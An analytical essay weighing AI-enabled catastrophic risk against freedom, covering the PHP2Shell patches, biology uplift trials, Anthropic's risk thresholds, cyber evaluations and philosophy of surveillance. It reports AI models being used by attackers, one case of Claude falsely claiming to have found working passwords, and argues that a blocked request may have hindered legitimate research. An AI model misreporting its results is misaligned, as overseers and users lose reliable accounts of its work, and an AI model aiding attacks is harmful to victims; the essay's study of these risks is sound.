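Repairing most of a program's flaws may not be enough to protect it. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If defenders repair 90 of the flaws, the chance is still 40%, and if they repair 99, it falls to 5%. Defenders gain most from the last few repairs, which is a reason to want AI that can search old code exhaustively. Software defenders also have a great advantage over people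 who protect buildings or bodies, because copying a fix onto another million computers costs almost nothing.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave incomplete data behind, which PHP later treated as valid.

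A developer had noticed the first signs of this problem in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it at the time. Each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

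AI-assisted audits changed this by showing how dangerous the problem was. On August 11 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported an attack that exploited it, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The Foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority and eventually worked around the clock. The public release came ten weeks after those reports.

The developers gave the largest web hosts the fixes in advance and asked them to keep quiet. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*), and banks in Japan went offline. The developers released the fixes the day after the leak.

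*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had already made their first attempts on October 17, and that mass attempts followed soon after the release. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

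Some attacks did succeed. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that one security firm had seen at least six by October 29. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese attacker. From a list of about 19,000 firewalls, which guard the edge of a network, the attacker selected 240 targets and broke into 24. On 22 of these, the attacker only installed a way to get back in. The other two led to servers that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, where the attacker obtained passwords and private keys. The attacker had to adapt the exploit to the firewalls and combine it with a separate Linux flaw. Dream also found evidence that the attacker had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

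The damage was small compared with what people had feared. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026) put the number of potentially affected systems exposed to the internet at over 22.6 million, yet no site running WordPress, the popular website software, was known to have been compromised. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes this to the secrecy before the release, which largely held, and to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Nobody can say how much each contributed. In December Irei was still asking whether the response had been an overreaction. The low number of break-ins can't settle that question, because it would be expected whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary.

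The case is good evidence that defenders can use AI to find and prove serious flaws in widely used software, but much weaker evidence that they will stay ahead of attackers. Two teams reported the same problem on the same day, so attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too. Amazon saw some exploitation before the flaws became public, by people who had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Getting better at finding flaws also doesn't help much if nobody can agree on how to fix them. On November 19 PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair in October, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

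This defence also relied on restrictions. The PHP Foundation had used Claude Mythos to scan the code earlier in the year, when Anthropic was offering the model only to selected defenders, as in Project Glasswing. The large hosts got their head start because the developers withheld information about the flaws from everyone else. Both restrictions were narrow, and the one on information was brief. Private citizens did not have to submit to monitoring, although many briefly lost access to a website or a bank.

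### Mapping dangers and reducing the number of attackers

Defences take years to build, so it helps to know which ones people will need. Ćirković makes two proposals to supplement the policing and global governance discussed in Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He considers both modest, because neither would require changing human nature or creating powers that a tyrant could abuse.

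Ćirković would first map possible technologies. The map would resemble the "tech tree" in strategy games, which shows what a player must invent before inventing something else. Researchers would work out what known physics allows and what each invention depends on, then mark the dangerous branches. He compares them to car mechanics, who can repair a car without knowing every part in detail because they know what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. If the map showed that a dangerous germ would become easy to make once two techniques had matured, work on a vaccine could begin before then.

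Nobody has seen enough civilizations fail to know their weak points as a mechanic knows a car's. Ćirković answers doubts about whether these weak points can be mapped by arguing that experts have often wrongly called things impossible, and that sceptics should bear the burden of proof. His argument justifies trying to map them, but not relying on the result. A detailed map would also help attackers, so researchers might have to keep parts of it secret. If governments used it to ban dangerous lines of research, scientists would lose some freedom, although the public would not need to wear cameras.

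Ćirković's other proposal is to oppose totalitarianism in order to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies have radicalised a significant fraction of these people, the "apocalyptic residual". He names the idea after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death in front of her during China's Cultural Revolution. She later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

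If he is right, oppressive monitoring could partly defeat its own purpose. In the earlier arithmetic, 8,000 willing attackers produced eight expected attacks a year. Monitoring that stopped 90% of those attacks would leave 0.8, or 1.6 if it also embittered enough people to double the number of attackers. That would still be far fewer than eight, and the number of attackers would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit of monitoring.

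A novel can make this kind of radicalisation believable, but it isn't evidence of how common it is. Even in Liu's story, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by extreme environmentalism. Opposing totalitarian government would be worthwhile even if it didn't affect the number of attackers. "Deprogramming" people with totalitarian beliefs, which Ćirković also recommends, is harder to reconcile with a free society, because officials would have to decide whose beliefs needed changing. Compulsory deprogramming of people who have done nothing wrong would violate the freedom of conscience that Mill put first, though a voluntary programme for people who want to leave a violent movement raises few objections.

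### When defence is not enough

The policy of favouring defence has an older name, differential technological development, which Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, supports the aim but thinks people often can't tell which technologies are defensive. A missile shield may make a country more willing to strike first, since it has less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine, which is more clearly defensive, could let an attacker release a germ and remain safe. The AI that found the PHP flaws for their developers could find other flaws for a criminal.

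What counts as a defence matters for freedom because a government could call almost anything one. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, but Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Testing a city's sewage and filming all its residents might both help to stop an epidemic, but only the sewage testing can be done while leaving people alone. Nielsen also observes that answering technology with more technology shifts power towards the people who understand it. Citizens who relied on automatic defences they could not inspect would keep their tools, but might still be subject to power they did not control.

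Markets are also likely to produce too little defence. Suppose a flaw will cost each of a million companies $10, and repairing it would cost $1 million. The repair would save the companies $10 million in total, but no single company would pay $1 million to save $10, and each would rather let another pay. PHP is in a similar position, because it is free and a large share of business depends on it. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026), Daubois, who works on PHP's security, describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and money. AI has added to their work. Between July and mid-October they dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

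Governments and large companies can fill some of the gap. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the 2024 audit that led to the first signs of the memory problem, and an OpenAI programme brought in Calif. Nielsen wants a liberal society's institutions, including its markets, to strongly favour protective technology, but he fears that making safety an absolute priority would harm the society in the long run. Paying for defence through taxes takes people's money, but it interferes much less with how they live than monitoring does.

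Attack may still be cheaper than defence, especially in biology, where filters have to be in a large share of the world's buildings before they slow an epidemic much. Software favours defenders more because they can copy a repair cheaply, but they lose this advantage on old machines that nobody updates. A country could therefore have excellent defences against most cyberattacks and poor ones against an engineered disease. Someone who prefers defences to restrictions has a much better case for leaving coding tools open than for allowing detailed help with biological viruses.

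Some attacks might have no defence. Nielsen describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people had invented. One example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers implausible. Another, which he finds plausible, is an easy way to make self-replicating machines that spread through the environment and are very hard to stop. He thinks people could protect themselves against such a recipe only by holding back the research that leads to it.

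## How much harm individuals can do with AI

The four positions differ first on the factual question of how much one person could do with an AI model that they couldn't have done without it. A burglar who learns to pick locks from a chatbot, for example, could have learned from a video. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm that AI adds beyond what search engines, textbooks and existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. The same kind of comparison can be made for any model.

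*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps, which amount to the following:

1. Specify who would attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

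Criminals could already write convincing fraudulent emails, and filters catch many of them, so a model that writes better ones adds only moderately to the existing harm. Hardly anyone could engineer a dangerous virus without help, and defences against a new one are poor. If a model did enable beginners to make one, it would greatly increase the harm individuals could do.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues thought the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse. They gave automated searches for software flaws as an example where the risk was low. They expected the answers to change as models improved, which has since happened for software.

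The choice of baseline can also hide a large risk. If each developer compares its new model only with the previous one, or with a rival model that people can already download, every release may seem to add very little risk while the total keeps growing. That comparison can help judge whether one company's restrictions still achieve anything, but not how much danger AI has added altogether.

### Beginners in a laboratory

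*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical biology. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

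The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes. The researchers gave participants goals without instructions and made them pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers do not explain the results. The researchers mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

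| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Chance of a result at least this good for AI if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 76% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main measure, but the other measures suggest it helped somewhat. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have reduced the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled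 it, though they put the probability that it helped at about 86%.

The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners have trouble recognising such mistakes. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

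These results favour freedom, at least for the models of that time. Blocking most biology questions in mid-2025 would have burdened many students and nurses, and there is little sign that it would have stopped many beginners who would otherwise have succeeded. However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

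Five of the 76 people without AI, about one in 15, also completed the core tasks. They had a fully equipped laboratory, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the work, so this doesn't mean that one beginner in 15 could make a virus at home. The result suggests that a lack of equipment and materials is a large part of what stops people, which is a reason for screening DNA orders.

### Why the trial settles little about current models

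Participants began the trial with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Anthropic alone has since released several generations of more capable models. A null result from 2025 would be good evidence about the 2026 models only if better models couldn't remove the obstacles that held participants back.

Some of the obstacles that beginners face in the lab will probably persist, because a model that only gives advice can't steady their hands or keep bacteria out of a dish. But the mistakes about DNA sequences and materials came from the models themselves, and people are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer of these mistakes. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could do.

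Much of the evidence on newer models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It puts even Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, in the same category.

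CB-1 is partly a precaution, so Anthropic can treat its models as a significant help to beginners even though Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in their trial. In a summary on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) admits that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes the threshold. The company therefore assumes that its models are dangerous until it has good evidence that they are not, while researchers running a trial start by assuming that AI makes no difference. Someone who accepts the presumption of liberty would want more than Anthropic's assumption before a government made the same safeguards compulsory.

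CB-2 concerns people who already have skills or money. In June Anthropic wrote that its decision to place Mythos 5 below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 because it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers after relying on their abstracts, and made errors that non-experts didn't notice. Such errors hinder beginners more than experts, who can correct them and keep the useful parts.

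Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 evidently saves experts a lot of time, but the plans they produced with it would probably not have worked.

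Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it, and he doubted the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Without a stated score, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is applying the threshold consistently. That matters to possible victims and also to biologists, since Anthropic decides how much of the biologists' work to block.

### Who has tried to misuse AI for biology

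In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how the company blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to affect how easily it spreads and evades immunity. *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted a foreign military laboratory's work on a mosquito-borne virus. *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the company couldn't determine whether the research in these cases was legitimate.

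The people in these cases were scientists. Together with the evidence that experts gain more from the models than beginners do, this is a much stronger reason to restrict advanced work with dangerous viruses than to restrict ordinary biology questions. But it is a problem for tiered access, because people like these are the most likely to pass vetting. If the grant application was for honest research, Anthropic has hindered a scientist whose work might have helped protect people from the virus.

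### Hacking ability in tests

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and came to different conclusions about its ability to find flaws and its ability to write exploits.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

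The gain in finding flaws was less clear. After Mythos Preview came out, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record among 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for Project Glasswing, so the organisations may have found more flaws partly because they searched much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious.

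These tests can make a model seem more dangerous than it would be in practice. In ExploitGym, one of the tests that Epoch AI used, the model receives a description of a software flaw and attacks the software with its standard protections switched off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a more realistic method, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these simulations. The model completed one of the attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

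Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like these became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Because open-weight models catch up so soon, this finding supports temporary restrictions like Anthropic's much better than permanent ones.

### What attackers have done with AI

Skilled groups have already used AI in real cyberattacks. foxphilip observes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI-assisted hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025, but discussed real incidents in 2026, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups. In November 2025 Anthropic described one campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but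 people chose the targets, built the system that directed the model and made the main decisions. Claude also hindered them at times by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

An experienced group could have done much of this without AI, only more slowly and with more staff. The same is true of the attacker who used Chinese models while exploiting the PHP flaws. For attackers like these, AI adds risk mostly by letting them attack more targets at once.

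Less skilled criminals may gain more from AI than skilled ones. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described one person who sold ransomware online for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written its hardest parts without Claude. Another criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish it. In February 2026 Amazon's security researchers described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks.

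The firewall attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, and didn't need any new flaws. When the defences were better, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target. AI let one person try a very large number of firewalls, many of which were poorly protected. A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, would have stopped most of these break-ins while barely limiting anybody's freedom.

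Ortutay reports that Anthropic now believes lone individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year ago. The published cases support a narrower claim, that a lone individual can do what used to take a small criminal team. The harm is serious for a hospital that loses its records, but the case for punishment and better defences is still strongest for these kinds of crime.

Nobody knows how common such crimes are. Developers can report only the misuse they detect on their own products, so their reports will not include someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Companies also have reasons to publicise cases that make them look vigilant and to keep quiet about ones they missed.

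### How many people want mass destruction

The argument for drastic restrictions depends on what Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. They are much rarer than criminals who want money. No data support Bostrom's guess that they make up more than one person in a million, and a survey would hardly help, since people planning mass murder would be unlikely to admit it.

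Some professions already give people the means to kill hundreds of strangers. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew his airliner into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators have blamed pilots for about five such crashes since the early 1990s, although some findings are disputed. If roughly 300,000 airline pilots were working at any given time over those 30 years, that is one deliberate crash for every 1.8 million years of a pilot's working life. At that rate, 8 billion people with the same means would commit more than 4,000 such acts a year.

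That calculation is only a rough guide. Airlines screen their pilots, so the rate among the public might be higher. But most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die and not cared who died with them, which is different from wanting to destroy civilization. Still, even a very low rate of willingness can mean thousands of people.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill many people and had considerable means to do so. It spent years trying to make biological weapons. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless strain from an animal vaccine, and there is no record of anyone falling ill. The cult then made the nerve gas sarin, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

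Both sides can use this example. If Aum's trained scientists failed at biology, a lone beginner with a chatbot would probably fail too. But a knowledgeable adviser could have corrected their choice of the wrong strain. Impure chemicals and poor equipment for spreading them were harder problems that advice alone might not have solved. How much a model would have helped Aum therefore depends on which of its failures came from ignorance and which from practical difficulty, as in the laboratory trial.

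The absence of successful attacks gives some information about the risk before AI. In the 30 years or so since the subway attack, nobody has killed a million people with a deliberately released germ. When an event hasn't happened in *n* years, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible yearly rate at about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 0.1 a year. This limits the product of two unknown numbers:

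people willing × each one's yearly chance of success ≤ 0.1

If 8,000 people are willing, as the earlier arithmetic assumed, each one's yearly chance of success can be at most about one in 80,000. If only one person in a billion is willing, there are eight such people, and each could have a yearly chance as high as one in 80. The historical record fits both cases equally well.

If 8,000 people are willing to carry out such an attack and only difficulty has stopped them, a model that removed the difficulty would be disastrous. If only eight are willing, the model would lead to far fewer attacks, but eight people who could each release a germ that killed millions would still be far too many. So even someone who is optimistic about human nature has a reason to support a narrow block on AI help with the deadliest biology, provided that models can make such attacks easy. The strongest evidence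 that they can't comes from a trial of models that were already out of date when its results appeared.

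## Whether a society can watch everyone and remain free

Suppose a government monitored everyone and thereby stopped every attempt at mass murder. It never accused anyone falsely, and no official ever misused a recording. Many people would still not call that society free. If they are right, better software and more honest officials could not fully answer their objection, which is to the monitoring itself.

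### Whether people have a right not to be known

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that acquiring knowledge about people does not in itself wrong them. Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) used the danger of biological and nuclear weapons to defend extensive government surveillance, and denied that there is a moral right to privacy. By such a right they mean a right that other people do not acquire true beliefs about you that you reserve for yourself and people you choose. Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, argue roughly as follows:

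1. A person can violate a right only by doing something or failing to do something.
2. Acquiring a belief is neither. It happens to people, and someone with open eyes can't help learning what is in front of them.
3. So acquiring a belief about someone can't violate that person's rights.

They compare beliefs with emotions. You may have a duty not to run away and leave a friend in danger, but you can't have a duty not to feel afraid.

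The ways people obtain and use information are actions, so they can violate rights. A burglar who breaks in to read a diary violates the owner's property rights, and a blackmailer who threatens to publish it commits a further wrong. Persson and Savulescu accept this and deny only that the reader's knowledge of the diary is itself a wrong.

Persson and Savulescu use the example of God to support their claim that people have no right to privacy. Many Christians believe that God knows everything about everyone and is morally perfect. If people had a right to privacy, God would constantly violate it and so could not be perfect, yet hardly anyone sees a contradiction in this belief. Persson and Savulescu consider this argument close to conclusive. They also imagine beings who can see through walls or read a mind at a glance, and so could learn everything about people without touching their bodies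 or property.

In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu concede that the law may protect privacy for the common good. They compare this with gun control. Merely owning a weapon wrongs nobody, but a state may restrict ownership because some owners will use their weapons to violate other people's rights.

That article replies to Jan Christoph Bublitz, who had criticised the book in the journal Neuroethics. One of his counterexamples was stalking, which many legal systems forbid. Persson and Savulescu answer that nobody has a moral right not to be followed or stared at briefly, and that the passage of time alone could hardly create one. They think the law may forbid stalking because people rarely take so much trouble unless they are planning something the victim would not agree to.

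This reply is weak. A neighbour who drills every night for a month violates people's rights, even though drilling for one minute wouldn't and no single minute makes the difference. The appeal to the stalker's plans also fails in the case at issue, where the watcher certainly has no bad plans. Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, points out that staring can make someone feel like an object whatever the starer intends. He adds that people who go out in public implicitly consent to being seen, but not to being stared at. The case for implied consent is even weaker for universal monitoring, because people can't avoid it by staying at home.

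Bublitz's other counterexample was a person who gawks at a woman lying naked and helpless in the street. Persson and Savulescu agree that this is wrong, but say the gawker is exploiting a situation that nobody could have created without violating her rights. They compare it to spending money that a stranger has transferred to your account by mistake, which they think is wrong although it violates no right of the stranger's. The comparison does not help them much, because in most legal systems the stranger has a right to get the money back, and it is natural to think that the woman likewise has a right that people look away. In their later reply to Lundgren, Persson and Savulescu accept that continuing to look "may well violate a right", but insist that the violation lies in the looking and not in the knowledge gained.

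Part of the disagreement is about words. Bublitz uses "privacy" to mean a right against the unlicensed "collection and use" of private information, while Persson and Savulescu use it to mean a right against its acquisition alone. Persson and Savulescu are probably right that nobody can have a duty not to end up with a belief. But a government that monitors its citizens also takes actions, since it passes a law, installs cameras and hires people to watch the recordings.

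Bublitz also argued that anyone who accepts property rights should accept rights to one's own person, including mental privacy. Persson and Savulescu reply that a being with super-senses could read a mind without invading the body. Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, adds that strong protection against mind-reading devices might also prohibit ordinary intrusions on one another's minds. No sensible right would forbid people to guess each other's moods from their faces. But just as the right against noise allows some drilling, a right to mental privacy could allow such guesses and still forbid a permanent record of everything a person feels.

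Munch's *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* offers a better account of what the right to privacy protects against. On this view, every violation of the right involves inquiry, which means trying to answer a question and taking steps towards the answer. If somebody hides a camera in your house and never looks at the footage, they have learned nothing about you, but they have started an inquiry they had no right to start. The same would be true of a government that stored everybody's conversations and read almost none of them. This account also explains the example of God, which Munch does not discuss, because a being who already knows everything has nothing to investigate.

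Munch describes what all violations have in common but not which inquiries are wrong, and even a real right can be outweighed by something more important. Persson and Savulescu suggest that a person might be obliged to die under torture if nothing else would save a million people from the same fate. Anyone who accepts something close to that must accept that monitoring could be justified if it were the only way to prevent a terrible epidemic. A right against monitoring would still matter, because a government would owe people a reason for monitoring them, and a promise not to misuse what it learned would not be reason enough.

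### A watcher that never does wrong

In *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, Königs (2022) imagines a democratic state whose monitoring is perfectly benign. Nobody can look at the data without permission, the state enforces only just laws, and its checks and balances remove any risk of later misuse. Königs admits the idea makes him uneasy but thinks objecting to such a system would be irrational.

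He reaches this view by separating two kinds of privacy. You lose control privacy when you can no longer decide who sees your information, and you lose access privacy when somebody actually sees it. Suppose you leave your diary in a café and a stranger keeps it for half an hour without opening it. You have lost control of the diary, but nobody has learned your secrets. Königs thinks losing control matters only because somebody may then read the information or misuse it. But being read by another person seems to him a harm in itself, even if the reader is virtuous and never tells anyone. He concedes that he is relying on intuition here.

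If he is right, the most troubling part of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon is the officer who watches and listens when the software flags something. Software that analysed a recording and deleted it would do little or no harm by itself. But Königs's state is benign partly because he stipulates that nobody could abuse it, which is a much stronger condition than that nobody does. Whether people under a benevolent watcher are free depends on whether anyone could abuse the system, and on which kind of freedom is meant.

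Negative liberty, or freedom from interference, could survive universal surveillance fairly well. A camera that only records doesn't stop anyone from walking, speaking or praying. It does remove options that require being unobserved, such as voting in secret or confessing something to one friend alone. If the watcher intervenes only to stop mass killings, the only other option people lose is to commit one, which they have no right to do, and the people who would have died keep their liberty.

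The loss is much greater if the government uses the same system to enforce every law. Königs quotes Edward Snowden, who revealed the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, as saying that total automated enforcement of even pet-ownership laws "would be intolerable". Legislators usually set penalties knowing that most offenders won't be caught. Suppose the fine for letting a dog off its lead is $200 and the chance of being caught is one in a hundred. An owner who does it 200 times a year can expect to pay $400. If monitoring catches every offence, the same owner owes $40,000 under the same law. To keep the expected penalty the same, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $2. It would also have to review its other penalties, and it would find bad laws that people tolerate only because they can break them without being caught.

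People don't have freedom as non-domination if whoever watches them answers to nobody. A watcher that knows everyone's secrets and can send the police to any house has the power of a kindly slave master, however well it behaves. The people it watches would escape domination only if it could do nothing except stop mass killings, or if they controlled what it did.

This also bears on Bostrom's idea of a standby monitoring system. Munch follows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in holding that a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls doesn't violate your right to privacy until they point it at your house. By that standard, an unused system violates nobody's right to privacy. Munch rejects the philosopher Carissa Véliz's broader view that you can violate the right by putting yourself in a position to invade someone's privacy, if you intend to do so in some circumstances.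 Munch may well be right about privacy, but anyone who cares about non-domination has reason to object before the system is switched on, because the officials who control it already have power over the people it could monitor.

Autonomy depends on how people respond to being watched. If they stop reading or saying things that might look odd, their judgment suffers. How often that happens is an empirical question. The table assumes that people think and speak as they did before they were watched.

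| Watcher | Negative liberty | Non-domination | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only mass killings, and answers to nobody | Mostly kept | Lost | Kept |
| Stops only mass killings, under rules that citizens control | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Kept |
| Enforces every law, under rules that citizens control | Much reduced | Mostly kept | Somewhat reduced, since people have less room to act on their own judgment |
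| Changes people's minds before they can do wrong, and answers to nobody | Reduced | Lost | Reduced, even if people never notice |

### The freedom to do wrong

The last row of the table comes from a thought experiment by Savulescu and Persson. Their God Machine is a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea, and they never notice. It does not prevent smaller wrongs such as petty theft.

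The philosopher John Harris thinks a machine like this would destroy a freedom that morality requires. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) starts from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people can choose well only if they can also choose badly, because "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He would rather society made terrible acts wrong, and gave people moral and legal reasons to refrain, than made the acts impossible.

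Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply with a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You decide rightly on your own, so the mechanism does nothing. You could not have decided otherwise, but you acted for the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, and you seem to deserve just as much praise. Harris compares this to being in a room that you don't know is locked, where you certainly aren't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that you can't leave, but say that if you want to stay, you stay freely.

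Their reply works for people who never think of committing murder, which is nearly everyone, because the machine changes nothing about their choices or character. It works less well for someone whose mind the machine changes. That person refrains from murder because something outside them altered their thoughts, so they deserve no credit. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything can be a moral enhancement if it denies people the possibility of autonomously choosing to try to be good.

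Even if the God Machine deprives people of something valuable, that loss has to be weighed against the harm to victims of the acts it would prevent. Persson and Savulescu quote Ivan Karamazov, who asks in Dostoevsky's novel why anyone should need to know good and evil if a child must suffer for it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, examines a more careful version of Harris's objection and finds that its defenders still have to explain why the freedom to fall is worth more than people behaving morally. Someone might manage to explain this for shoplifting, but it is hard to see how anyone could for the murder of a million people.

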